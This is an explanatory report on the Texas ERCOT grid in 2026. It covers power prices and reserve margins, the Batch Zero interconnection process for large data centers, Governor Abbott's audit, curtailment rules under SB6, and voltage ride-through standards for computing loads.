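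Wamsted and Feaster credit solar and batteries with keeping power prices low. Solar and battery capacity grew very quickly and clearly helped, but gas was also cheap. On 22 July, gas near Houston cost $2.49 per million British thermal units (Btu), compared with a five-year average of $3.63 for that date. Dividing the power price by the gas price shows how expensive power is after allowing for fuel. Using S&P Global's figures for daytime power, this ratio was about 31 on 22 July, compared with about 19 for the five-year average. Traders therefore expected a somewhat tight day, but cheap gas hid part of the effect on power prices.

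The surplus began before 2026. When reserves ran low, the market added a surcharge to energy prices. Jeff McDonald, who directs ERCOT's independent market monitor, reports in *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT* (2026) that this surcharge averaged $7.46 per megawatt-hour in 2021, $1.27 in 2023 and 2 cents in 2025, the lowest since it began. Reserves that could respond immediately averaged more than 11 GW in 2025, about twice the average for 2016–2022.

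McDonald thinks ERCOT holds more reserves than it needs, which lowers energy prices and weakens the incentive to build new plants. ERCOT answers that immediate reserves are a poor measure of safety because wind can drop and batteries can run down. McDonald replies that if those risks were substantial, shortages would have become more common, but shortages have become much rarer. This argument is strong for ordinary conditions, and the heat of 2026 strengthens it. It is weaker for rare events such as a long winter storm, which could cause a shortage after several calm years.

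### What forward prices imply for 2027–2030

A forward price is what buyers and sellers agree on now for power delivered later. Vistra's *ERCOT – Weekly Market Update* (2026) noted in August that prices for 2027 and 2028 were falling because the grid had handled record demand and data centers were arriving late. Its November update described 2027 as the cheapest year and said data center demand was supporting prices for 2028 to 2030. Vistra owns power plants and sells power to businesses, so it has an interest in how customers see the market, but those customers can easily check traded prices.

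This pattern fits Goldman's view that the market will tighten only slightly by 2027 and much more by 2030. It is weak evidence for an actual shortage, because summer forward prices in Texas in 2024 and 2025 were two to three times what power later sold for, even a few weeks before delivery, according to Ascend Analytics' *Can ERCOT's Energy Supply Keep Pace with Soaring Demand Appetite?*. Sellers charge extra partly because they risk heavy losses if they promise power and then cannot produce it during extreme weather. Ascend also attributes much of the fall in forward prices during 2026 to cheaper gas.

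An annual average price also hides the hours when power is scarce. Suppose power normally costs $40 per megawatt-hour, but the price hits the $5,000 cap for 20 hours. The annual average rises by only about $11. If the plants that set the price burn 8 million Btu of gas per megawatt-hour, a gas price increase of $1.40 per million Btu would have the same effect. A buyer who sees a forward price of $51 cannot tell from that price alone whether traders expect dangerous shortages or more expensive fuel.

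Today's low prices are even weaker evidence about 2030. They show that Texas had enough power in the summer of 2026, with the plants and customers it had then. Ascend warns against treating them as proof that the long-term problem is solved. It estimates that a plant could earn more than $180 per kilowatt of capacity in 2023 from hours when prices were above $500, but less than $10 in 2025. After a year like 2025, investors have much less reason to build for 2030.

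Prices could also rise quickly if demand speeds up. In *Fossil generation could rise with faster-than-expected growth in data center power demand* (2026), the EIA modeled ERCOT demand growing 50% faster in 2026 and 2027 than the agency's forecast of about 10% a year, with no additional power plants. The average wholesale price in 2027 rose by $37 per megawatt-hour, or 79%, with the highest prices in late summer, when wind is usually weakest. In the other main markets, faster growth raised the average price by only $2.10. So far, ERCOT's demand has grown more slowly than the EIA originally forecast.

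## Deciding which data centers may connect

How fast electricity demand grows in Texas depends partly on how many data centers ERCOT allows to connect, and when. For years, utilities studied each request separately. In June 2026, the PUCT approved Batch Zero, a joint study that replaced this method. Governor Abbott's audit interrupted Batch Zero before ERCOT had finished sorting the requests.

### Why studying requests one at a time failed

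Before 2022, developers of large sites dealt directly with their local utility, and nobody coordinated requests across the state, according to ERCOT slides published by NARUC, the association of state utility regulators. ERCOT introduced an interim process in 2022 and a uniform one in 2025, but it still handled projects in sequence. The utility studied whether the grid could serve a new site, then sent the results to ERCOT for approval.

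ERCOT designed its rules for 40 to 50 large loads at a time. In 2025 it received 225 new requests, according to Kristi Hobbs, the ERCOT vice president cited in Lloyd Gosselink's *ERCOT Develops New Batch Study Process for Large Load Interconnections*. A company only had to fill out an information form to join the queue (Cobler, 2026, *Texas grid regulator to consider new rules for data centers*).

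Each new project could also make earlier studies out of date. Suppose the lines into a county can carry another 800 MW, and the utility's study finds enough room for a 500 MW campus. Another developer then proposes a 400 MW site nearby. Together they need 900 MW, so the utility has to redo the first study to find out which lines to upgrade. If a third developer applies, the utility has to start again. ERCOT (2026) describes these restudies as costly and blames them for delays. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) adds that utilities had to coordinate with one another and that the backlog kept growing.

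In a joint study, ERCOT puts all the eligible projects into one model of the grid. It can then see which projects compete for the same lines and plan upgrades for the whole group. ERCOT is the first US grid operator to study large customers this way. It held more than 80 meetings about the new rules, which took effect on 11 July.

### A 500 MW campus goes through Batch Zero

A developer that wants to build a 500 MW campus and open the first building in 2028 would need at least one ERCOT-approved study by 10 July 2026 to enter Batch Zero. This can be a steady-state study, which checks whether lines would overload, or a stability study, which checks whether the grid would recover after a fault. By the same date, the developer would also have to submit a computer model of how the campus would behave during a disturbance.

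ERCOT's Planning Guide (2026) then gives the utility until 24 July to confirm the rest. The developer must control enough land, though an option to buy or lease it counts at this stage. It must disclose any substantially similar requests, its progress on permits, its backup generators and how it plans to buy power. It must also post financial security of $50,000 per MW, which comes to $25 million for this campus.

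ERCOT next decides whether the campus is Base Load, which keeps its existing allocation, or studied load, which competes for whatever room is left. A site that is not yet running can become Base Load by two main routes, and the developer needs only one of them:

- The developer has ordered all equipment that takes at least 18 months to arrive and has told the utility to build the connection. It must also be the end user or have a long-term contract with one.
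- The developer has the necessary local approvals and binding contracts with a general contractor and a substation contractor.

Both routes also require firmer control of the land than an option, payment for the direct connection, and a complete set of valid studies.

The security for Base Load depends on the upgrades the site needs. If the site needs none, the security can be zero. If the campus relies on a regional transmission project, the developers share the cost in proportion to their megawatts. A $600 million project for 3,000 MW of new large loads would cost $200,000 per MW, so the 500 MW campus would have to post $100 million. If the utility has no suitable cost estimate, the flat $50,000 per MW generally applies.

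Suppose the developer has met every condition of the first route but completed its studies and agreements only in April 2026. If it had finished by 4 March, ERCOT would have accepted the studies automatically. ERCOT reviews projects that finished between then and 10 July in date order, and accepts a project's studies only if they include every earlier project in the area. If a neighboring 400 MW campus finished in February and the developer's studies left it out, those studies are invalid and the developer's 500 MW campus becomes studied load.

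If the old study found no need for upgrades, the developer may have posted nothing. It now has to find $25 million within seven business days, after up to eight business days for notice and any dispute.

ERCOT then studies the whole batch and gives each project a yearly allocation for 2028 to 2032. The campus might receive this one:

| Year | Developer's plan (MW) | ERCOT's allocation (MW) |
|---|---|---|
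| 2028 | 200 | 100 |
| 2029 | 400 | 100 |
| 2030 | 500 | 300 |
| 2031 | 500 | 300 |
| 2032 | 500 | 500 |

In this example, the utility finishes one line upgrade in time for 2030 and another in time for 2032. Energy Central's *As data centers jostle to get on Texas' grid* gives a similar case, in which a developer asks for 500 MW by 2028 and gets 100 MW at first. ERCOT can also grant the full request or make the project wait for a later batch.

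The developer has 30 days to accept by signing an agreement with the utility. Some developers will probably decline, which changes how many new lines Texas needs, so ERCOT runs a second study before it publishes a final transmission plan. That plan was originally due in fall 2027. ERCOT planned to accept applications for the next batch, Batch 1, starting in summer 2027.

### How ERCOT sorted the requests

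Vegas gave state senators a preliminary count as of 28 July. The count covered only studies and models, so ERCOT still had to check land, money and disclosures.

| Status | Demand (GW) | Projects | Average size (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible as Base Load | 65 | 150 | 433 |
| Eligible, but ERCOT had yet to choose between Base Load and studied load | 25 | 49 | 510 |
| Eligible as studied load | 114 | 127 | 898 |
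| Excluded, no model | 20 | 47 | 426 |
| Excluded, no qualifying study | 274 | 315 | 870 |

The eligible projects add up to 204 GW, close to Vegas's total of about 205 GW. That is 41% of all requests but more than twice the record peak. The 49 undecided projects are the ones, like the imaginary campus, whose studies ERCOT had to check in date order.

Projects eligible as studied load are on average twice as large as those eligible as Base Load, so many of the largest campuses in Texas depend on the joint study. If all 127 developers posted security, the total would be about $5.7 billion.

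Many developers struggled to meet the technical requirements. By 20 August ERCOT had reviewed 290 models and found only about 18% acceptable on first review. The rest needed corrections, and developers who fail to make them in time lose their place in the batch.

### Who gains and who loses

Developers who completed the old process by 4 March 2026 gain the most, because they generally keep the capacity it gave them. Projects that helped justify new lines in a 2024 plan for the Permian Basin, the oil region in West Texas, also qualify as Base Load.

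The cutoff date therefore mattered a great deal to developers, who lobbied over it in comments listed in ERCOT's report on the rule. Crusoe, which builds AI data centers, asked for 1 June instead of 4 March, while Engie and Satoshi Energy asked for 10 July. Schaper Energy Consulting warned against disrupting studies and agreements that were complete. In the final rules, ERCOT kept 4 March for automatic acceptance and allowed later studies only if they passed the check against earlier projects.

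A developer without an approved study can be excluded even if it has a tenant, land and plenty of money, while one with an approved study, an option on land and $50,000 per MW can stay in without a tenant. Of the 41 requests for exceptions ERCOT received, 21 were to waive the study requirement, and it does not plan to advance those.

In its March *PGRR Comments* (2026), the developer IREN supported joint studies but objected that the draft had no method for dividing megawatts among projects. If two campuses compete for the last 300 MW on a line, that method could determine which gets built.

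The financial test favors large companies. A developer with an investment-grade parent can offer the parent's guarantee, while a smaller one must provide cash or a letter of credit from a highly rated bank. Jessie Horn, a senior counsel at the PUCT, called the $50,000 per MW requirement an incentive to ask for the right amount of power, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. A developer who requests 500 MW but expects to use 300 MW has to post an extra $10 million.

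The flat rate of $50,000 per MW gives other electricity customers some protection if a developer abandons a project after a utility has started an upgrade. But a long new line could cost much more than that per MW.

### What the transmission lines allow

Even Base Load projects may have to wait for transmission upgrades. If a project qualified because of a planned regional upgrade, ERCOT may count its Base Load as zero until the upgrade is finished and study it for an allocation in the meantime. If an increase in a site's demand depends on an upgrade that isn't on ERCOT's list of transmission projects, ERCOT assumes the upgrade will be finished in 2034, two years after the last allocation in Batch Zero, unless it gets an estimate from the utility.

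The connection must also be laid out so that the failure of one piece of equipment, or of two lines on the same towers, cuts off no more than 1,000 MW of demand. A 500 MW campus by itself is too small to exceed this limit, but a 1,200 MW campus cannot depend on a single line.

Developers with studied load can get more power sooner in one of two ways. They can let ERCOT cut their use when nearby lines are overloaded, in return for power before all the upgrades are finished. ERCOT estimated that it would need eight to 12 months to build the software for this. Or they can build their own power plant and limit what they take from the grid. A 500 MW campus with 300 MW of generation might cap its grid use at 200 MW, so it would need less capacity on the lines.

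Batch Zero rations transmission capacity, and its entry tests do not cover whether Texas will have enough power plants. A campus next to a strong transmission line could receive its full 500 MW even if the state is short of power at 9 p.m. Batch Zero therefore does not provide the limit on demand that Ascend's forecast relies on.

### Governor Abbott's order

Abbott ordered the verification and audit on 3 August, four days before ERCOT was due to classify the projects. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) lists the additional information he demanded:

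- who owns and controls the project
- how much power it will use, and whether it will bring its own generation
- how much water it will use, from what source, and how it will cool its computers
- what tax breaks, grants or other public money it relies on
- how it will limit noise, light, traffic and other effects on its neighbors

ERCOT must deny a connection to any project that breaks existing requirements or fails to comply with the audit. Abbott complained that some data centers had not answered an earlier state survey about water and power. Inside Climate News reported that only 28 companies had responded.

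ERCOT paused the Batch Zero study the same day. Large loads except data centers and crypto mines, such as factories, could still get approval to switch on. The pause also did not affect medium loads, although their developers have to answer the questions about community effects.

The audit has two parts. In the first, ERCOT checks whether projects in Batch Zero meet the entry tests. It can ask for purchase orders, contracts, deeds and bank statements, and it can inspect sites due to start before April 2027. This part involves about 300 data centers, according to Utility Dive. The second part, the community review, covers data centers and crypto mines of 25 MW or more that are not yet running. *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (Weber, 2026) puts the number of data centers in this review at over 400.

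On 20 August the PUCT excused ERCOT from the deadlines it could no longer meet. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026) followed on 3 September. Projects kept their classification only if they passed verification, corrected their models and obtained any exceptions they needed. Developers of excluded projects could use ERCOT's dispute process.

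Weber (2026) reported in *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* that by 18 September the audit was underway and ERCOT had published its community questions. ERCOT planned to file its report on community effects and the verification report on 10 December. The study results were due on 9 April 2027, but ERCOT's general counsel, Chad Seely, told the PUCT in August that ERCOT would miss that date. He did not give a new one.

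### The case for the audit and the case against

ERCOT had already planned to verify projects, but only a sample of them, and while the study was running. Checking them all first helps avoid rework. Base Load projects get their capacity before studied loads do, so a false claim by one developer can take capacity from another. If ERCOT discovered a false claim halfway through the study, it might have to recalculate the other allocations, much as utilities had to redo their studies under the old process.

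The audit could also produce data that the state has failed to collect. Texas cannot plan its water supply around data centers if most of them do not report how much water they expect to use.

Public consent is another argument. In a June poll by the University of Texas at Austin and the Texas Politics Project, 56% of respondents opposed data centers in their communities, including 42% who were strongly opposed. Among rural respondents, 62% were opposed. An audit may not reduce this opposition. ERCOT's August plan sets no limit on water use or noise, so a project could report severe effects and still qualify. ERCOT also treats customer-specific information from utilities as confidential and plans to name unresponsive developers only in a confidential version of its report, so residents may learn little about nearby sites.

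Abbott was running for reelection, and the schedule ensured that no large data center would get permission to switch on before the vote. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the audit came late and that he could have summoned the legislature to pass new laws. Her criticism of his motives helps explain why ERCOT halted the whole process in August instead of verifying projects as it went along, but it does not make the checks less useful.

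The main objection to the audit is its cost. The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that it could delay 49.8 GW of data center demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is up to $300,000 per MW, or $150 million for a 500 MW campus, which is six times the financial security it must post.

More than 34 GW of the 49.8 GW comes from projects that were not close to opening. The rest comes from the 17 sites that needed only final approval (6.6 GW) and the candidates to start in the first half of 2027 (8.8 GW). Some of the later projects might have run late even if Abbott had not intervened, because ERCOT already had too little time to review all the models by its August deadline.

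Gibson Dunn's lawyers argue that the order is not a moratorium on development, and developers can keep building. But they have to spend the money without knowing when ERCOT will let them connect. The effects could still be serious for a developer with a finished building and a tenant waiting. Uncertainty may do more harm than a fixed delay, because the developer cannot tell a lender when the campus will earn money.

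Skybox Datacenters and the bitcoin miner Mara were among the companies that committed to Abbott's standards within a week, Patel (2026) reported in *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*. These commitments required little of the companies at the time, because ERCOT did not publish its detailed community questions until September.

### What the pause does to the reserve margin

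In the short run, the pause leaves Texas with more spare power. If the 17 finished sites increase their use evenly over five years, they will add about 1.3 GW in the first year. At summer 2026 capacity and peak demand, that would lower the reserve margin from about 15% to 13.5%. But the pause began after the July peak. If ERCOT resumes approvals in early 2027, many of these sites could be running by that summer, and most of the benefit would disappear.

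If a longer pause kept both these sites and the candidates for early 2027 from connecting before the end of that summer, demand would be about 3 GW lower than planned, assuming the same even pace. That would raise the reserve margin by almost four percentage points. Medium data centers can still connect, which would offset some of this effect.

Studied loads cannot add to demand in 2027, because their developers must plan to start no earlier than 1 January 2028. A long delay to Base Load projects could push their demand into the same period as the first studied loads. ERCOT's older forecast already showed the largest yearly rise in demand between 2027 and 2028, so such a delay could make demand harder to meet in 2028, even if it eased demand in 2027.

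The pause could also reduce supply, because it delays the demand forecast that power plant investors are waiting for. If they put off gas plants that take years to build, the market could be tighter in 2030 even though demand started later.

Jefferies analyst Julien Dumoulin-Smith warned in August that the next legislative session could extend the delay, Utility Dive reported.

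## What data centers must do in a shortage or a grid fault

ERCOT can still give orders to a data center that has permission to connect. In a shortage, ERCOT may need it to use less power. During a grid fault, such as a lightning strike on a line, ERCOT needs it to keep drawing power, because suddenly losing several thousand megawatts of demand can destabilize the whole grid. In 2025, Texas lawmakers addressed shortages, and in July 2026 the PUCT approved rules for faults.

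### Whom ERCOT can order to cut

*S.B. No. 6*, a Texas law that took effect on 20 June 2025, gives ERCOT its powers in a shortage. It mainly covers sites of 75 MW or more that request a new or larger connection, so most of it doesn't apply to older sites that don't expand.

| Type of site | What ERCOT can require | When |
|---|---|---|
| Has backup generators that can supply at least half its demand but cannot export to the grid | Run the generators or cut use | After ERCOT has used its other market services, apart from reserves that respond to frequency |
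| Sits beside a power plant that was already operating on its own by 1 September 2025 | Cut use or switch to backup, under conditions the PUCT sets | Before an expected emergency |
| Connected to high-voltage lines after 2025 | Take part in forced outages | When ERCOT orders utilities to disconnect customers |

Certain critical industrial and natural gas sites are exempt from the last rule.

Because of the 50% threshold for backup generators, ERCOT could order a 500 MW campus with 250 MW of backup to run its generators, but not a campus of the same size with 240 MW. The second campus would still be exposed to forced outages. The law also does not let anyone exceed emissions limits, which can restrict how long diesel generators run.

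ERCOT must treat cuts in grid use by sites with backup generators as forced outages when it adjusts prices. Otherwise the drop in demand would lower prices, and power producers and investors would not see the shortage.

In a status report for May 2026, ERCOT (2026) listed the trigger for these orders as not started. The trigger can take effect only after the PUCT adopts a rule.

### Data centers beside existing power plants

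Lawmakers worried that data centers would buy the output of existing plants and leave less for everyone else. In Freestone County, a 760 MW data center plans to draw power directly from a 1,099 MW gas plant. If both ran at full power, the plant would have 339 MW left for the grid.

ERCOT has 120 days to study such a deal, and the PUCT then has 60 days to decide. If the PUCT misses its deadline, the deal counts as approved. The PUCT approved the Freestone arrangement in May 2026. A month earlier, it approved a 265 MW data center at a 265.5 MW wind farm in Armstrong County, according to ERCOT's *Grid Reliability, Data Centers, and Net-Metering Arrangements* (2026). In both cases, the data center must cut its power use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of an instruction, and the power plant must send its full output to the grid.

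Crusoe, the developer of a second data center at the wind farm, and Ensign, the planned operator, argued that the new site should not face the same conditions because the two data centers together would use about 525 MW, twice what the wind farm can produce. The PUCT rejected the argument on 23 July. The 260 MW site must also be able to shut down completely within 30 minutes, if necessary by opening a physical breaker. It cannot earn money from demand-reduction programs tied to the arrangement, Utility Dive reported.

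The developer was right that cutting the first data center's use by 265 MW already helps the grid as much as returning the wind farm's full output. But the commissioners reasoned that the second data center could then use the wind power itself. On a still evening, when the wind farm could supply very little, both sites would depend almost entirely on the grid, and cutting their use would free 525 MW.

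Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, thinks such projects now essentially need enough backup to run without the grid for a meaningful period. He called this an untested assumption and pointed to a proposed Amazon campus beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant as the case to watch.

In August Vegas told a state house committee that these conditions would not apply to a new generator coming online now together with a data center. A new plant does not reduce the supply to existing customers, but this rule does not let ERCOT call on it in an emergency.

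### The control room's new tool

ERCOT built software called the Large Load Curtailment Manager to send these orders. According to *New Market Facing Functionalities* (Hartmann and Badri, 2026), the software forecasts reserves so that operators can see when they may need to curtail load. An operator chooses a group of sites, the number of megawatts to cut, how much warning to give and when the cut should end. The software then picks sites from the group at random and sends them electronic instructions. A separate screen compares each site's actual reduction with its target.

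ERCOT plans to send three public messages for each event: a warning, an order to act and an all-clear. It wants people to know that several messages in a short time can describe one event and do not by themselves mean there is an emergency.

The tool's first version, due in late June, handled only data centers beside existing plants. Later versions were to cover sites with large backup systems, voluntary early cuts and federal emergency orders. ERCOT (2026) wrote in its June monthly report that it still had to bring live readings from these sites into the tool and prepare companies to receive its instructions. It also lacked rules on registration and performance. In September it was still drafting those rules and invited companies to discuss them on 6 October, according to its *Workshop to share proposed operational framework for implementing SB6-related Large Load curtailments* (2026).

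The tool could therefore do little for the grid in the summer of 2026. The data centers in the first two approved arrangements total 1,025 MW. Even if they had all been running at full power on 22 July, shutting them down would have reduced the record peak by only about 1%.

### Paying customers to use less

Customers can also offer flexibility voluntarily. Butler (2026), in *ERCOT Operations*, describes several ways to do this:

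- **Direct dispatch.** ERCOT raises or lowers the customer's demand through the same system that dispatches power plants. The customer can also sell reserves.
- **Standing by.** A customer earns money for being ready to cut when ERCOT sends an instruction or when a relay detects low frequency.
- **Emergency response.** Contracted customers cut within 10 or 30 minutes. ERCOT can call on them when immediately available reserves fall below 3,000 MW.
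- **Voluntary early curtailment.** Registered customers cut within 30 minutes when those reserves fall below 3,100 MW and cannot recover within half an hour. ERCOT's systems did not yet support this option in June.

Senate Bill 6 adds another service that pays sites of 75 MW or more to cut their power use, with at least 24 hours' notice. That much notice suits winter storms, which forecasters can usually predict, better than a power plant failure on a summer evening. The law excludes customers that already cut their use when wholesale prices rise. This keeps ERCOT from paying for reductions it would get anyway, but it also rules out many of the most flexible customers.

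The strongest existing incentive to cut demand comes from transmission charges. Many large customers' bills depend on how much power they use when grid demand peaks in each of four summer months. If transmission costs $70 per kilowatt a year, a 500 MW site that shuts down during all four peaks saves $35 million a year, although it may use the lines the rest of the time.

Other customers then pay a larger share of the cost of those lines. The incentive also rewards cuts during the afternoon peak instead of after sunset, when the grid is most strained. Lawmakers told the PUCT to consider alternatives, including charges based on peaks in several seasons or on longer periods. A charge that covers more of the evening would give customers a reason to use less power then. If the PUCT weakened the summer charge without replacing it, peak demand could rise by several gigawatts.

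### Miners, AI training and AI services

Cryptocurrency miners are the easiest large computing customers to interrupt. Their machines perform many independent calculations, so a miner that stops loses only the income from the hours it is off. A site that earns $80 of bitcoin per megawatt-hour loses money by running whenever power costs more than that.

Idle AI equipment costs far more. If the equipment for 1 MW costs $30 million and lasts five years, it costs about $685 an hour, before counting lost sales. The highest real-time price on 22 July was $378 per megawatt-hour, so pausing would have cost more than it saved. At the $5,000 price cap, pausing would save money unless the data center's contracts promised customers uninterrupted service.

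Training an AI model can take weeks, and engineers can save its progress and resume later, so training is more flexible than services that answer users' questions immediately. But thousands of chips often work on the same training job, and slowing some of them can hold up the rest. Companies racing to release a model may also refuse to delay training. Operators of AI services can delay work that isn't urgent or send requests to data centers elsewhere that have spare capacity.

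A small trial in Phoenix in 2025 suggests that software can manage these differences. Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours by slowing or pausing flexible jobs while protecting urgent ones. The jobs still met their performance targets. The cluster probably used only a few hundred kilowatts, so the trial is weak evidence about whether the owner of a 500 MW campus would accept such cuts.

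During the January 2026 storm, miners in Texas cut their power use far more than data centers did. This may be partly because of how much of each type was running, but the storm gave planners little reason to assume that AI data centers will replace miners as a source of flexibility.

### What a four-hour pause would be worth

Suppose 20 GW of new data centers are running at full power on a summer evening in 2030, and a quarter of that demand can pause for four hours. If the pause covers the whole shortage, the data centers add 15 GW to the peak instead of 20 GW.

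The pause would cut total demand in 2030 from 120.3 GW to 115.3 GW, based on the actual 2026 peak and ERCOT's expected baseline growth. If Texas started with a 15% reserve margin and supply grew by 6% a year, the margin in 2030 would be 14.7% with the pause and 10% without it. A 14.7% margin is almost enough to keep the market out of what Goldman calls critically tight.

This is a best case because it depends on pausing at the right time. A pause from 5 to 9 p.m. ends as the hardest hour begins, while one from 7 to 11 p.m. covers that hour but does not reduce the afternoon peak. If the shortage lasts eight hours, operators can split the sites into two groups that pause in turn, but this reduces demand by only 2.5 GW at any moment.

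Four-hour batteries have a similar limit, and ERCOT's consultants count a new battery at 55% of its capacity on a summer evening. At that rate, the 5 GW of flexible demand would count as 2.75 GW, and the margin would be 12.5%. The sites might do somewhat better than batteries because they don't have to recharge.

In a long winter storm, the pause would help much less. If power plant outages stayed at 20 GW for three days, a four-hour pause each day would offset about 4% of the missing energy. Backup generators could do more if they had enough fuel and their permits allowed them to run that long.

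### Bringing new power plants

Some proposals would require data centers to bring new supply with them. The effect depends heavily on how regulators count that supply. A 500 MW data center needs 575 MW of effective capacity to leave the grid with a 15% margin on its own demand. At the shares used earlier for new plants on a summer evening, it would have to build or finance one of these:

| New supply | Installed capacity needed (MW) |
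|---|---|
| Gas plants, counted at 90% | 639 |
| Four-hour batteries, counted at 55% | 1,045 |
| Solar farms, counted at 7% | 8,214 |

A rule that required only 500 MW of installed capacity would let a developer build 500 MW of solar and cover just 35 MW of its demand at night. A rule based on effective capacity would mostly lead developers to build gas plants. If a developer buys a scarce turbine that would otherwise have gone to a new plant on the grid, Texas gains no capacity overall.

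A data center that leaves the grid entirely needs its own spare equipment. To guarantee 500 MW, it might install three 250 MW turbines so that it can lose one. On a shared grid, the same spare turbine could protect many customers. An isolated plant can't supply power to anyone else in an emergency, even if the operator has agreed to pause the data center.

In a June presentation, Texas RE (2026) described a US Senate bill meant to encourage data centers and factories to build off-grid power systems. It expected developers to support the bill because they would face less regulation, and utilities to oppose it because they would lose revenue. Households could also pay more if utilities have already built lines and must recover the cost from fewer customers. But a data center that never needed those lines could spare Texas the expense of building them.

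### How a brief dip in voltage becomes a large loss of demand

Data centers can also leave the grid without anyone asking them to. Their equipment is sensitive to voltage, so their backup systems act quickly:

1. Lightning or failed equipment causes a short circuit, and voltage drops at sites in the surrounding area.
2. Within milliseconds, a data center's backup system detects the drop and moves the computers to batteries.
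3. Protective equipment on the grid isolates the damaged line, usually in about a tenth of a second, and the voltage recovers.
4. The computers are still running, but the site draws little or no power from the grid. It may start its generators and stay off the grid until staff switch it back, which can take hours.

One site's departure is usually harmless. If many sites nearby have similar settings, they can all leave at once.

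Power plants then produce more than customers use. Large generators on the Texas grid normally spin in step at a frequency of 60 cycles per second, or 60 hertz (Hz). Demand acts like a brake on them. When much of that demand disappears, the generators speed up and the frequency rises.

Engineers estimate how fast the frequency initially rises by multiplying the lost demand by 60 Hz and dividing by twice the energy stored in the spinning machines. If those machines store 200 gigawatt-seconds, losing 3.2 GW of demand raises the frequency by about 0.48 Hz per second, and losing 5.9 GW raises it by about 0.89 Hz per second.

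Plants and batteries normally respond within seconds and bring the frequency back down. If they respond too slowly, generators may disconnect to avoid damage. If too many disconnect, the surplus of power could turn into a shortage. Voltage can also rise when lines suddenly carry less power, which may disconnect more equipment.

Even a large reserve of generating capacity does not prevent this, because the problem starts with too much power. The risk can be greatest on a sunny, windy spring day, when demand is low and solar and wind farms have displaced many of the spinning generators.

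### When data centers have dropped off before

In July 2024 a failure on a transmission line in northern Virginia caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. About 1,500 MW of data centers switched to backup power. Some of their systems counted the dips and, after several within a minute, stayed off the grid until staff reconnected them. Frequency and voltage rose, but operators kept the grid stable.

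In 2026, data centers in the same regional market, PJM, dropped 3 GW of demand within seconds, according to *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026). PJM is part of the eastern US grid, which is much larger than the Texas grid and can absorb a loss of that size more easily.

ERCOT has identified many smaller incidents in Texas since October 2022 in which data centers or crypto mines dropped off the grid during an ordinary fault, although the grid's own protective equipment worked as designed. Gravois (2026), in *Large Electronic Load Ride-Through Requirements*, told engineers in February that some computing sites also drew 150% to 200% of their normal current while the voltage was low. To maintain its output at a lower voltage, a power supply must draw more current, which can pull the voltage down further.

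### Why one report says 3,200 MW and another 5,000 MW

ERCOT warned in its June monthly report that four groups of large loads could together lose more than 3,200 MW in a fault. ZeroHedge, in a June article about Goldman, put the possible loss at more than 5,000 MW. Both figures come from the same ERCOT study, but 3,200 MW is a safety threshold and the higher figure is a simulated loss.

Cheng (2026), in *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads*, presented the results on 21 May. ERCOT modeled about 20 GW of large loads, including eight planned sites due to switch on before July, and simulated faults at 147 points on the grid. It found four groups that could each lose well over 5,000 MW:

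| Group | Main location | Approved capacity (MW) | Simulated loss (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North Central Texas | 6,684 | 5,957 |
| 2 | North Central Texas | 6,510 | 5,791 |
| 3 | West Texas | 5,760 | 5,438 |
| 4 | West Texas | 6,141 | 5,914 |

The word "collectively" is misleading, because each group could exceed the threshold by itself. Adding the four losses would also be wrong. The groups' approved capacities total about 25 GW, more than the study included, so some sites must belong to more than one group.

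The simulation assumed that every site used its full approved capacity. None of the groups was actually using more than 3,200 MW. ERCOT had earlier identified that amount as the most demand the grid could lose while keeping its frequency stable, according to its *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026). The 5,000 MW figure therefore describes what could happen as the sites grow if nobody fixes or limits them.

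The results also depend on how well engineers can predict the sites' behavior. In slides for a June workshop, ERCOT (2026) acknowledged that the industry had no standard model for large computing sites and that the data customers supply still had gaps. A site could be more or less sensitive than the simulation assumed.

According to Cheng and Huang's *Interim LL VRT Assessment Update* (2026), ERCOT is tracking the groups' power use and working with transmission companies on plans to reduce the risk. If a group approaches 3,200 MW, ERCOT may limit that group's use, even when Texas has plenty of power. For Group 1, that would mean holding the vulnerable sites to about 54% of the demand they could lose in the simulation.

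The limit might have to be even lower, because a fault can disconnect a data center directly, even if its equipment could have tolerated the voltage dip. Under a preliminary ERCOT method, if a fault directly disconnected an 800 MW site that could have tolerated the dip, the vulnerable sites nearby could use no more than 2,400 MW in total.

Since February, planned large loads have also had to go through a quarterly stability study before they switch on. If a new site could push the possible loss above 3,200 MW, ERCOT will let it connect only with an operating limit.

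### The standard that Texas approved

On 9 July the PUCT approved a ride-through standard known as NOGRR282, which took effect on 1 August. It covers sites of 75 MW or more where computing accounts for at least half the demand, ERCOT specifies, so it includes crypto mines as well as data centers. It requires them to stay connected through voltage disturbances for at least these times:

| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time connected |
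|---|---|
| Above 120% | No requirement |
| Above 110%, up to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | Continuous |
| 80% to just under 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to just under 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 35% to just under 50% | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds |

Sites must also stay connected indefinitely at frequencies from 58.8 to 61.2 Hz, and for 299 seconds somewhat outside that range.

If a fault lowers the voltage at a 500 MW campus to 60% of normal for a tenth of a second, the campus must stay connected. It may reduce its power use in proportion to the voltage, to 300 MW, but must generally return to at least 450 MW within two seconds after the voltage recovers. Until 2028, new sites may reduce their use further if their equipment can't do better. Later sites must keep drawing power through such a dip or use a backup system that returns them to the grid within half a second of recovery.

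The standard also bans systems that disconnect from the grid just because they have counted several voltage dips, which was the problem in Virginia. If the equipment cannot avoid disconnecting this way, it must tolerate at least six dips in 90 seconds.

ERCOT relaxed some limits in its February draft after discussions with the industry. The final version requires sites to tolerate voltages of 110% to 120% for one second, down from two. It also lets their current during a voltage dip reach 150% of the normal maximum for up to half a second, where the draft capped it at 125%.

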